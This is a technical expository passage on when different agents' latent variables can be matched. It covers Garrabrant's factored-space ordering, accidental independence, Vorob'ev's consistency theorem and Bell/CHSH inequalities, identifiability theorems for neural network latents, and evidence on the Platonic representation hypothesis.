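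Suppose the two bits have these probabilities, with the value of Z in brackets:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1% (Z = 0) | 9% (Z = 1) |
| X = 1 | 81% (Z = 1) | 9% (Z = 0) |

X is 0 with probability 10% overall, Z is 0 with probability 10%, and both are 0 with probability 1%, so X and Z are independent. X and Y are dependent, because X is 0 only about 1% of the time when Y is 0. Pearl's method could not be used to determine from this dependence alone whether X affects Y, Y affects X, or something else affects both, whereas Garrabrant's method also uses Z.

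Take any model in which X and Z are orthogonal, and write h(X) for the history of X in it.

1. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(Z).
2. X and Z are orthogonal, so no factor in h(X) is in h(Z). All of h(X) must therefore lie in h(Y).
3. Exchanging X and Z in this argument shows that all of h(Z) lies in h(Y) too.
4. Z is not constant, so h(Z) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X), so X is strictly before Y.

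The argument works however many hidden outcomes or factors the model has. By symmetry, it also puts Z strictly before Y.

In the talk, Garrabrant takes this to be about concepts as well as time. For example, a symbol might be 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. We could also describe it as "grue" or "bleen", depending on the exclusive-or of its number and colour. Colour then comes before grueness, which gives some content to the intuition that colour is the more basic concept.

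The agents can agree about the order even if their latents do not match. Suppose Alice uses X and Z as her factors, while Bob builds X from two hidden bits, A and B, each 0 with probability 0.316. In his model X is 0 only when both bits are 0, which happens 10% of the time, as required. Both agents put X before Y. But when X is 1, the data do not determine A, so if Alice adopted Bob's model, her A and his could still differ. The method establishes an order among functions of the observations, which are determined latents, but does not determine how hidden factors relate.

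A longer example has both features. Garrabrant infers that the first of three bits is before the second and the second before the third, using the additional fact that the third is independent of the first given the second. His model has 12 hidden outcomes for 8 observed ones, because the factor behind the third bit has three values: 0, 1 and "copy the second bit". When the last two bits are equal, nobody can tell from the data whether the third was a copy, just as nobody could tell whether Bob's coin had stuck.

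### Independence by accident

Step 2 relied on X and Z being orthogonal, but Alice and Bob have observed only that X and Z are independent. The theorem concerns independence under every product distribution on the factors, and Alice and Bob have seen only one distribution.

The following program shows that the gap exists. It first chooses Y, which is 1 with probability 18%. If Y is 1, it chooses X by a fair flip, and if Y is 0, it sets X to 1 with probability 81/82. This reproduces the table exactly. The program's three factors are Y, the choice of X used when Y is 1, and the choice of X used when Y is 0. The history of Y contains only the first factor and the history of X contains all three, so Y is strictly before X.

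In this program, X and Z are independent only because of its particular probabilities. If we raise the probability that Y is 1 to 30% and change nothing else, X and Z are both 0 with probability 0.9%, whereas independence would require 2.5%. In the model with factors X and Z, X and Z remain independent whatever the factors' probabilities are. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) calls this robust kind of independence structural.

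Garrabrant's method therefore has to exclude the program by assumption, by requiring a model to represent the listed independences as orthogonality. Without some such requirement, no strict order would follow, because, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor. In that model, all non-constant variables have the same history. So among the hidden spaces that make the right predictions, the method quantifies only over those in which the independences are structural.

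One defence is that accidental independence is improbable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent if they are independent throughout some open region of a factored space's product distributions. Accidental independence therefore requires exactly tuned probabilities, and an agent whose beliefs are spread smoothly over the program's three probabilities would assign the observed coincidence probability zero.

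But an agent whose beliefs are spread smoothly over all distributions on the four outcomes would also give exact independence a probability of zero. The defence works only for agents who already think that X and Z might be separate sources. Such an agent will increasingly favour that hypothesis as data accumulate, because it fits the data with two adjustable probabilities instead of three. This reasoning makes sense for an unknown mechanism, but not for variables that somebody has chosen in a way that produces the coincidence.

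Median splits do this. Let X be whether a person is taller than the median height and Y whether the person is older than the median age. Both are even splits, and whenever two yes-or-no variables are even splits, each is independent of whether they match. It would be absurd to conclude that height comes before age.

The coin from the start of the report has the same property. Each flip is independent of whether the two flips match, although the flips depend on each other. If Alice treats only the first flip's independence of the match as structural, she infers that the first flip is strictly before the second. Bob infers the reverse if he treats only the second flip's independence of the match as structural. They agree on every probability, and each has a two-factor model that reproduces those probabilities. If they treat both independences as structural, no model exists, because the history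 of the match would have to lie within the combined histories of the two flips while sharing no factor with either.

This failure is an instance of a general difference between orthogonality and probabilistic independence. A variable that is orthogonal to each of two others is always orthogonal to the pair, a property called composition. Probabilistic independence does not always have this property. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) surveys when it holds and derives new sufficient conditions for discrete variables. If every observed independence is structural, composition must hold, so a distribution that violates it must have some accidental independences. But the violation does not identify which ones are accidental, and Alice and Bob would have to agree on this before they could agree on an order.

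### How much the method can infer

Most distributions have few independences. When all four outcomes of two bits are possible, the only pairs of non-constant variables that can be independent are X and Y, X and Z, and Y and Z. If the 1% in the table were 1.1% and the 81% were 80.9%, all three pairs would be dependent, so the single-factor model would be admissible and the inferred order would disappear. A change this small is hard to detect, and no finite sample can establish that an independence is exact. Natural latents were also fragile under small changes in predictions, but they at least had an approximate version with error bounds.

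Garrabrant suggests a way to draw inferences without relying on independence. A model with n two-valued factors has only n adjustable probabilities, while a distribution over m outcomes has m − 1. For example, three hidden bits behind eight observed outcomes can produce only a three-dimensional subset of the seven-dimensional space of distributions. If the observed distribution lay in such a subset, that would be evidence about the hidden factors even if no two observed variables were independent. He offers this as a research direction and does not develop it into a method.

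*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) raises a related problem for causal inference in general. It argues that structural principles can motivate exact independences only in some cases, and looks for patterns of association to use instead when it is unclear what intervening on a variable would mean. In the two-bit example, Y is such a variable if X and Z are the factors, because changing Y by changing X leads to a different outcome than changing it by changing Z. Garrabrant's theory allows for this ambiguity. In it, a variable has a clear counterfactual only if its value determines every factor in its history, or if the factors it leaves open don't affect what we want to know.

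Garrabrant also did not know whether any algorithm could always decide if a given order follows from a list of orthogonality facts. Searching models can refute an order by finding a counterexample, but it can never confirm one, because there are infinitely many models. A limit on the size of the models that need checking would solve this in principle, but checking them all could still be infeasible. A set of 24 outcomes has more than 10²¹ factorizations, and the hidden set may be larger than the observed one.

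### Several levels of description, and infinite spaces

The 2024 paper puts more emphasis on the method's ability, which causal graphs lack, to handle variables at different levels of detail together. Suppose Alice describes a gas by the energies of all its particles, Bob describes it by their average, and a thermometer gives a noisy reading of that average. We learn nothing more about the reading from the energies once we know the average, or from the average once we know the energies. The rules for inferring independence from a causal graph would then imply that the reading is independent of the gas altogether, which is false, so no causal graph represents all three variables correctly. A factored space can represent them because its rules allow one variable to be a function of another.

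Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to convert any causal graph over discrete variables into a factored space. Each variable gets a separate factor for every combination of values its direct causes can take, as X did in the program that chose Y first. One variable is then an ancestor of another in the graph exactly when it is strictly before the other in the factored space. Translating a graph this way therefore loses nothing, but it adds many new variables whose independences may be accidental.

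These results assume finitely many outcomes. With infinitely many factors, a variable may have no smallest set of factors that determines it. Suppose each factor is one flip in an infinite sequence, and the variable is whether the sequence contains finitely many heads. We can ignore any finite number of flips and still answer from the rest, so no flip belongs to every determining set. The intersection of those sets is therefore empty, and the empty set does not determine the answer. If we still define the variable's history as that intersection, the variable is orthogonal to itself, as a constant would be. Garrabrant thinks this might be acceptable, because under any distribution that makes the flips independent, one of the two answers has probability one.

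*A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) covers general probability spaces. It starts with a family of independent variables and shows which other independences follow. When we condition on a variable, the history becomes a random set of factors, because the factors that matter can depend on the value observed. This lets the theory include continuous quantities, but agents must still decide which of the independences they observe are structural.

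## Three or more agents: when pairwise matches do not fit together

Two agents who agree on the observables always have at least one coupling, but with three agents, couplings chosen separately for each pair may be incompatible. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have a private latent, and these latents A, B and C are fair bits independent of the observables. Alice and Bob may assume that A and B always match, since nothing they observe rules it out. Bob and Carol may assume the same about B and C, while Alice and Carol may assume that A and C always differ. Each assumption describes a valid coupling of two agents, but no joint distribution of all three bits satisfies all three assumptions, because if A = B and B = C, then A = C.

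A joint distribution exists for any number of agents, because the conditionally independent coupling works for any number of latents. Conflicts can arise only when the agents choose particular matches pair by pair.

For three fair bits, we can calculate exactly which choices fit together. On any draw, either all three bits agree or one is the odd one out. Bob's bit differs from Alice's when either of them is the odd one out, and similarly for the other pairs. Solving for the probability that Bob is the odd one out gives

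½[P(A ≠ B) + P(B ≠ C) − P(A ≠ C)]

and the formulas for Alice and Carol have the same form. The probability that all three agree is whatever remains. If none of the four numbers is negative, they describe a valid joint distribution. In the example, Bob's number is −1/2 and the other three are 1/2 each, much like the negative weights that reproduced the hat with two tickets. A theorem by the philosopher Arthur Fine, which *Constructing quantum games from a system of Bell's inequalities* (2009) describes, gives the corresponding conditions for any three two-valued variables.

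Agents could unintentionally arrive at conflicting matches if each pair charitably assumes as much agreement as possible. Suppose Alice's latent is red or green, Bob's is red or blue, and Carol's is green or blue, each with equal probability and regardless of X. Alice and Bob can agree at most half the time, when both have red. The same limit applies to Alice and Carol with green, and to Bob and Carol with blue, so the three assumed rates add up to 1.5. But no colour is available to all three agents, so at most one pair can agree on any draw, and in a joint distribution the rates can add up to at most 1.

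### Overlaps without cycles

The general result comes from game theory. Vorob'ev (1962), in *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions*, considered distributions over overlapping groups of variables, where any two distributions match on the variables they share. He proved that a joint distribution over all the variables always exists if the pattern of overlaps has no cycles. If the pattern has a cycle, some distributions that match on every overlap have no joint distribution.

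*On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (Barbosa, 2014) gives a simple test for cycles. We remove any variable that belongs to only one group, then drop any group that now lies inside another, and repeat. The pattern has no cycles if this eventually removes everything. With the groups {A, B} and {B, C}, we can remove A, then C, then B. With {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, we can't remove any variable because each belongs to two groups.

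*Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) explains that running the test backwards shows why the theorem works. We add the groups one at a time, joining each to the earlier ones by the conditionally independent coupling. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) shows that this coupling has the highest entropy of all the ways to join two distributions. It also points out that database researchers found Vorob'ev's condition in 1983, apparently without knowing of his work, when they asked whether a collection of tables could come from one large table. The paper compares the problem to the Penrose triangle, an impossible object whose corners each look possible.

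Alice, Bob and Carol each have a model that covers their own latent and X. These three groups of variables share only X, so they form no cycle. A coupling for Alice and Bob covers {A, B, X}, and one for Bob and Carol covers {B, C, X}. These also form no cycle, so the agents can choose both couplings freely. A separately chosen coupling for Alice and Carol closes the cycle and may conflict with the other two. Ten agents have 45 pairs, but they can safely choose only nine couplings without checking for conflicts, for example by having everyone translate to and from Alice.

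Determined latents avoid the problem because they are all functions of the same X. With three agents, one determined latent is enough. If Alice's latent is f(X), any coupling Bob and Carol choose includes X, so it also fixes how their latents relate to hers. A conflict therefore requires at least three undetermined latents.

### Chains of translation

Suppose Alice can translate her latent into Bob's, and Bob can translate his into Carol's. In a joint distribution, A and C can differ only if A differs from B or B differs from C, and therefore

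P(A ≠ C) ≤ P(A ≠ B) + P(B ≠ C)

The combined error rate is then at most the sum of the individual error rates, so twenty translations in a row with an error rate of 1% each have a combined error rate of at most 20%. In the example with three private bits, the left-hand side of the inequality is 1 and the right-hand side is 0. The inequality fails because no joint distribution has all three probabilities.

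A chain of translations can fail even if each one has a low measured error rate, when the tests use different draws. Suppose someone tests the translation from Alice to Bob on news reports and the one from Bob to Carol on recipes, and finds an error rate of 1% in each case. These results do not limit the error rate of the whole chain on news reports, because nobody has tested the translation from Bob to Carol on news reports.

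The inequality also shows why nearly determined latents can conflict only slightly. After 50 flips of the coin whose lean has a strength of 3/4, the best guess of the lean is wrong less than 0.05% of the time. The guess depends only on the flips, so Alice, Bob and Carol can all make the same one. Any two of their leans therefore differ at most 0.1% of the time in any coupling.

### Observables that nobody measures together

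So far, all the agents have agreed on the distribution of X. But X consists of several measurements. If nobody ever makes them all at once, the data give only the distributions of smaller groups of measurements, and these groups can also form a cycle.

The best-known case comes from physics. Two boxes stand far apart, and each has a switch with two positions. On every trial, the experimenters set both switches at random, and each box produces +1 or −1. Let L1 and L2 be the left box's results for its two positions, and R1 and R2 the right box's. Each trial reveals only one L and one R, so the four observable pairs form a cycle from L1 to R1 to L2 to R2 and back to L1.

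If the four results have a joint distribution, the chain inequality applies with three links:

P(L2 ≠ R2) ≤ P(L2 ≠ R1) + P(R1 ≠ L1) + P(L1 ≠ R2)

Physicists usually write this in terms of average products. Since ⟨LR⟩, the average of L times R, equals 1 − 2P(L ≠ R), the inequality becomes

S = ⟨L1R1⟩ + ⟨L1R2⟩ + ⟨L2R1⟩ − ⟨L2R2⟩ ≤ 2

This is the CHSH inequality, which John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969 as a testable version of an earlier result by John Bell. S also cannot be below −2, and the minus sign can go in front of any of the four terms, so there are eight inequalities in all.

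Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, use an example in which each result is +1 or −1 with equal probability (they write 0 and 1), and the pairs differ this often:

| Pair | Chance that the results differ |
|---|---|
| L1, R1 | 0 |
| L2, R1 | 1/4 |
| L1, R2 | 1/4 |
| L2, R2 | 3/4 |

Under any joint distribution, the three links would limit L2 and R2 to differing at most half the time. In the table they differ three quarters of the time, which makes S 2.5, so no joint distribution fits. Yet each row is an ordinary distribution, and each individual result has the same probability in every row where it appears.

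In 1982, Fine proved that the eight inequalities are also sufficient, so the four results have a joint distribution whenever all eight hold. Halliwell (2014) gives two short proofs in *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem*. The theorem assumes that the position of one switch does not change how often the other box produces +1, a condition physicists call no-signalling. *Contextuality, Complementarity, Signaling, and Bell tests* (2022) notes that the logician George Boole studied inequalities of this type in 1862 as necessary conditions for a joint distribution.

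Quantum mechanics predicts values of S up to 2√2, or about 2.83, for suitable measurements on entangled particles. Storz, Schär and colleagues tested this in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits* (2023), using two circuits 30 metres apart. Random number generators chose the settings, and both measurements finished before light could have carried either choice to the other side. The researchers counted every trial, so they could not have selected a misleading subset. Over more than a million trials, S was 2.0747 ± 0.0033. That is only slightly above 2, but the probability of such a result if the inequality held was less than 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

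The experiment rules out explaining the results by a latent that is unrelated to the random settings and that, once its value is given, leaves each box's result dependent only on its own switch and independent of the other box. If such a latent existed, we could draw it and, from it, all four results, which would give them a joint distribution. They have none, so no such latent exists. Abramsky and Brandenburger prove that such a latent exists exactly when a joint distribution does, for this experiment and for much more general ones.

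Papers disagree about what the violation means. *Contextuality, Complementarity, Signaling, and Bell tests* holds that it means only that no joint distribution exists, and that talk of influences between distant particles obscures this. *A Note on Bell's Theorem Logical Consistency* (2020) objects to the further claim that Fine refuted Bell. Bell showed that local latents imply the inequality, and this remains true even though Fine found that the inequality is equivalent to the existence of a joint distribution. The objection seems right, because saying that no joint distribution exists restates the violation without offering a rival explanation.

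### Unrelated variables

Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala (2015) conclude more generally, in *Context-Content Systems of Random Variables*, that variables from the same context, meaning roughly that someone records them together, are jointly distributed, while variables from different contexts have no joint distribution at all. Dzhafarov and Kujala call the latter *stochastically unrelated*, which is different from being independent.

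Dzhafarov (2015), in *Stochastic Unrelatedness, Couplings, and Contextuality*, illustrates this with the weights of one group of people before a diet and of another group after it. Independence is a property of pairs of weights, but nothing in the procedure pairs a person in one group with a person in the other. We can impose a coupling by inventing a pairing, but there are many ways to do this and none is more correct than the rest. Dzhafarov insists that there is no true joint distribution to discover. On this view, whether Alice's lean equals Bob's has no answer until they have a procedure for pairing the two.

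Dzhafarov argues that no single sample space, however large, can have all random variables defined on it. For any set of standard normal variables, we can introduce another that has zero correlation with each of them. If one space held every variable, we could apply this to the set of *all* standard normal variables. The new variable would then belong to the set and have zero correlation with itself, which is impossible because a standard normal variable has a correlation of 1 with itself.

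In this theory, the experiment with two boxes has eight variables, because L1 measured alongside R1 is a different variable from L1 measured alongside R2. A coupling of all eight always exists, but the system is *contextual* if no coupling makes the two versions of each result equal as often as their separate distributions allow. This test reduces to Fine's when the two versions of each result have the same distribution. Human answers often violate that condition, and the limit on S then rises by the amount that the averages shift. For example, if the average of L1 changes by 0.1 when the right-hand switch moves, and nothing else changes, the limit rises from 2 to 2.1.

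The main objection is that somebody must first decide which variables measure the same thing. Dzhafarov gives the example of a survey that asks two questions in either order. The system may turn out to be contextual if we treat a question as the same whether it comes first or second, but there is nothing to compare if we treat "asked first" and "asked second" as different questions. Dzhafarov accepts that the mathematics does not determine which description to use. This may be harmless for a physicist or a psychologist, but it is a serious limitation for Alice and Bob, who wanted to find out whether their variables are "the same".

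Abramsky and Brandenburger keep the four original variables and treat the lack of a joint distribution as a finding about the measurements. If someone could measure all four variables together without changing the statistics of the pairs, a joint distribution would exist. None exists, so the measurements must be incompatible, and this follows from the data without any quantum theory. Their account is limited to data that satisfy no-signalling, so it does not apply to a survey where the first question changes the answers to the second, whereas Dzhafarov and Kujala's theory does.

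### Agents who gather data in different circumstances

Everyday data can conflict in the same way for ordinary reasons. Suppose three clinics each use two of three tests: a blood test, a scan and a questionnaire. Every test is positive for half the patients at each clinic that uses it. The blood test and the scan disagree for 10% of patients at Alice's clinic, the scan and the questionnaire disagree for 10% at Bob's, and the questionnaire and the blood test disagree for 40% at Carol's. No single population could produce all three figures, because the first two limit the third to at most 20%. Probably Carol's clinic has different patients, or giving blood affects how people answer the questionnaire.

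We should not expect large objects to behave like the entangled circuits either. Barbosa considers measurements that give only an average over many particles in each of several regions. If no-signalling holds and each region has at least as many particles as there are kinds of measurement, the average behaviour always has a joint distribution. For example, with two kinds of measurement and two particles, one could make a different measurement on each particle, and averaging over both assignments removes the cycle. The result does not cover small fluctuations around the averages.

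The agents can at least tell from the conflict between the clinics that they do not share one distribution of X. Without Carol's data, they would see no conflict. Alice's and Bob's figures form a chain, so a joint distribution exists, but the blood test and the questionnaire could disagree for anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. Suppose Alice's latent is the blood result and Bob's is the questionnaire answer. Both are functions of the three tests, but the data do not fix how they are related. The rule that determined latents have only one coupling requires the agents to agree on the distribution of all of X, not just on overlapping pieces of it.

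The clinics can solve this by giving all three tests to the same patients. Networks trained on different kinds of data need paired examples for the same reason. The experimenters with the two boxes cannot do this, because each box has only one switch.

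## Neural networks trained separately

Two trained neural networks are easier to compare than two people in one way, because anyone can run both networks on the same photograph and record their activations. Unless a network adds random noise as it runs, its activations are a function of the input, so they are determined latents. If Alice and Bob each train such a network and run both on the same inputs, only one coupling of their activations is possible.

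The activations may still not match, as when Alice's network detects animals and Bob's detects daylight. Networks that learn the same task from the same data can also have different latents. In the simplest case, one network's latents are a rotation of the other's.

### Rotated latents

Suppose Alice's network generates pictures of a disc from two latents, its size Z1 and its brightness Z2, which are independent and have standard normal distributions. A decoder g turns the two numbers into a picture. Bob's network uses

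W1 = (Z1 − Z2)/√2 and W2 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2

which are Alice's latents rotated by 45 degrees. They are also independent and standard normal. Bob's decoder undoes the rotation and then applies g, so it generates exactly the same pictures with the same probabilities.

Alice's network has one latent for size and one for brightness, while Bob's has one for "large and dim" and one for "large and bright". The pairs match as a whole, because each pair is a function of the other, but the individual latents do not match. Alice's size latent has a correlation of at most 0.71 with any latent in Bob's network.

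Bob could also rotate each point (Z1, Z2) by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The normal distribution has constant density on any circle centred on the origin, so this leaves the distribution unchanged, and his decoder can again undo the rotation. But the discs of average size, which lie on a straight line in Alice's model, lie on a spiral in Bob's.

The problem also arises for data that aren't normally distributed. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed how to construct independent latents for almost any continuous data. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights. Alice's latents are a person's height percentile and their weight percentile among people of the same height. Bob's are the person's weight percentile and their height percentile among people of the same weight. Both pairs of latents are independent and uniform, and both reproduce the data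 perfectly. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result about networks that are supposed to learn one latent for each factor of variation. For any model with independent latents, infinitely many other models generate the same data with latents that each depend on all of the original ones.

### What identifiability theorems assume

An identifiability theorem excludes such alternatives by adding assumptions about how the world produces the data, how the network learns, or both. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) presents one such theorem. LeJEPA is a method for training an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, on pairs of related inputs, such as nearby frames of a video. The encoder must give related inputs similar outputs, and its outputs as a whole must have a standard normal distribution, which prevents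 it from giving every input the same output.

The theorem assumes a world with n independent, standard normal latents z, which an unknown process turns into observations. Each observation has a partner, whose latents are

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh normal noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two. Let h(z) be the encoder's output when the world's latents are z. Training minimizes the average squared distance between h(z) and h(z′). The theorem states that this distance is at least 2(1 − ρ)n, and that it reaches this minimum exactly when h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

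For the proof, note that each output has variance 1, so bringing partners closer together is the same as raising the correlation between their outputs. We can split any output into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using a standard set of uncorrelated polynomials. The part of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ between partners. If that part accounts for a share wₖ of the output's variance, the total correlation is

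w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

This is at most ρ, and it equals ρ only if the output is entirely linear. Since the output must also be normally distributed, the linear map must then be a rotation.

For example, suppose there is one latent, and Bob's encoder reproduces it but reverses its sign whenever it is between −1 and 1. His output is still standard normal, so the second requirement does not exclude this encoder. But the linear part makes up only 36% of the output's variance, and for ρ = 0.9 the correlation between partners' outputs is at most 0.79. The encoder maps 0.99 to −0.99 but leaves 1.01 unchanged, so it separates some partners that were close together.

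If Alice and Bob both reach the minimum training loss, a rotation takes her latents to his, so the theorem excludes the spiral but allows the 45-degree rotation. The theorem also has an approximate version. For ρ = 0.9, if the outputs have the right variances and correlations and the training loss is 0.018 above its minimum, the total squared error is at most 0.11.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. If the latents are independent and keep the same distribution as they change by additive noise, the method is guaranteed to recover them linearly only when they are Gaussian. In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, linear regression recovered up to 1,024 latents with an R² above 0.999. They then trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the assumed Gaussian process, R² reached 0.95. When the angles came from an arm carrying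 out tasks, the overall R² never exceeded 0.5, even though the same program drew the images.

They accept that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the real world's latents are Gaussian. Alice and Bob must also agree on which inputs count as related. Suppose Alice pairs successive video frames, and Bob pairs photographs of one object under randomly chosen lighting. Lighting hardly changes within her pairs but varies independently within his, so training does not reward his encoder for representing it.

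*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves a theorem that assumes class labels, each affecting only some of the concepts, instead of Gaussian latents. In one example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "shell" and "ocean". If a learned model gives the same distribution of pictures as the true model for every class, and uses no more links between labels and concepts, it separates the concepts found only in sharks from those of turtles. These two classes are not enough to separate "predator" from "sleek body", but a sufficiently varied set of classes identifies every class-dependent concept, up to reordering the concepts and rescaling each one.

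Labels can therefore exclude even the 45-degree rotation. Suppose one label, "elephant" or "mouse", affects only size, and another, "day" or "night", affects only brightness. Alice's latents need two links to the labels, while Bob's rotated latents need four, so the rule favouring fewer links selects Alice's. But if one label affected only "large and dim" and the other only "large and bright", the same rule would select Bob's, so the agents need to share the labels as well as the pictures.

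*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao et al., 2026) applies the approach to language models. It assumes that discrete concepts, such as tense and sentiment, generate both a text and its next word, and that the text and next word are independent given the concepts. If the text also nearly determines the concepts, and a few technical conditions hold, the model's activations are approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts given the text.

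The conditions do not determine which concepts these are. Suppose Alice's concepts are tense (past or present) and sentiment (positive or negative), and Bob replaces sentiment with whether a text is "past and positive or present and negative". The assumptions about probabilities concern only the concepts taken together, and Bob's pair contains the same information as Alice's, so the theorem applies equally to both. Liu and colleagues require concepts to be interpretable by humans, which presumably excludes Bob's new concept, but that is not a condition on the data. They acknowledge that many decompositions fit the same activations, and they prefer those in which few concepts are active at once.

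All three theorems avoid the coupling problem by assuming that the observations determine the true latents, or nearly do. None of them would apply to a coin's bias after two flips, because two flips leave the bias very uncertain.

### Nearly equal predictions

One identifiability theorem requires no assumptions about the world. Most classifiers and language models turn an input x into a vector of M numbers f(x), the embedding, and have another vector g(y) for each possible label or next word y. The probability they give y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors vary in all M dimensions, then their embeddings are related by an invertible linear map.

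The proof is the same as the one for the belief vectors of minimal models, except that it uses the logarithms of p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x) for M suitable labels y, with y₀ a reference label, instead of the probabilities of future strings. This substitution works because each logarithm equals f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two networks can predict nearly equal probabilities, with an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, even when no linear map comes close to relating their embeddings.

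An example needs only two dimensions and four labels. Alice's network places the labels 90 degrees apart around a circle, in the order cat, dog, ship, truck. Bob's uses the order cat, ship, dog, truck. Each network represents a picture as a vector of length 1 in the direction of its label, and each label's own vector has length 10. Both networks assign the correct label a probability of 99.99%, and the divergence between their predictions is about 0.0007 bits. Longer label vectors would make the divergence smaller. But "ship" is opposite "cat" in Alice's arrangement and at right angles to it in Bob's, so no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

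Given a picture of a cat, Alice's network assigns "dog" 22,000 times the probability of "ship", and Bob's network reverses the ratio. Both errors are so improbable that this difference barely affects the divergence, just as whether the channel worked barely affected it in the example of the million-bit strings. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities, and prove that if two networks are close by this measure, a linear map approximately relates their embeddings.

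The effect also occurs in practice. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, performed about equally well but sometimes had very different embeddings. On artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other in the new distance and had more similar embeddings. The problem may affect language models less than classifiers, because the next word is often uncertain and training then rewards accurate probabilities for many alternatives.

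In the example with four labels, each network's embedding is still a function of the other's, since the label can be recovered from either. The latents therefore match even though their geometry differs. Experiments on trained networks mostly measure geometry, so a difference they find does not by itself show that the latents differ.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim that separately trained networks converge is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper conjectures that as networks grow and learn from more varied data, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text.

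The mathematical argument for the hypothesis starts from a sequence of events Z. Pictures and captions are two ways of observing these events. A network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time, and the best possible network gives observations a and b embeddings whose inner product is, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and each of these belongs to only one event. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as their captions do. The image network and the text network therefore learn the same similarities, apart from a constant, without either having seen the other's data.

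The one-to-one assumption makes the event a function of the picture alone and of the caption alone, so the event is redundant. It also makes the picture and the caption each a function of the event, so the event is a mediator. The argument thus assumes that pictures and captions have an exact natural latent, and the theorem about natural latents would already guarantee that Alice and Bob could translate it.

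Huh and colleagues recognize that real observations do not correspond one-to-one with what is observed. For example, words cannot fully describe a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to convey a belief in freedom of speech in a photograph. They suggest that two networks can align only as far as their inputs share information.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as an explicit assumption that one latent space generates all observations, and notes that most recent methods for aligning representations assume this implicitly. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic interpretation, arguing that representations cannot converge to the probability distribution of events because that distribution is not a representation. This objection seems mostly a matter of wording, since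 in the mathematical argument representations converge to a specific table of similarities. The assumption that a single set of events lies behind all the data is more questionable.

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. These pairs supply the coupling, since an image network cannot take a caption as input. For each pair, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. Better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models, but the highest shared fraction was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Unrelated lists would share about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

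### Coarse and fine agreement

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger networks can appear more similar than they are. Some measures of similarity give higher scores to wider networks even if their activations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck.

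To correct for both, they shuffled the captions and repeated the analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Shuffling keeps the images and captions but breaks the coupling between them, so any remaining similarity is due to chance. They then rescaled the original scores so that typical scores from shuffled data became zero. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its global similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

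Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether the shared neighbours are close. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest are the nearest 1%, and a picture may count as a neighbour only because the collection has nothing more similar. When they kept the list at ten neighbours but enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned images, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the same test, scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language also stayed stable when the list grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%.

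Vision and language models agree on broad categories and disagree on finer distinctions. For a photograph of a car, the vision model may find other cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions that mention the same make. Part of the disagreement arises because captions omit details that the picture shows. Longer captions did increase agreement, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model organize fine detail differently. That is plausible, although even their 500-word captions leave out much of what a picture shows.

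They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the earlier upward trend when ability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a knowledge test and alignment with a vision model was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after another model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Performance on mathematical problems had no significant relationship with alignment.

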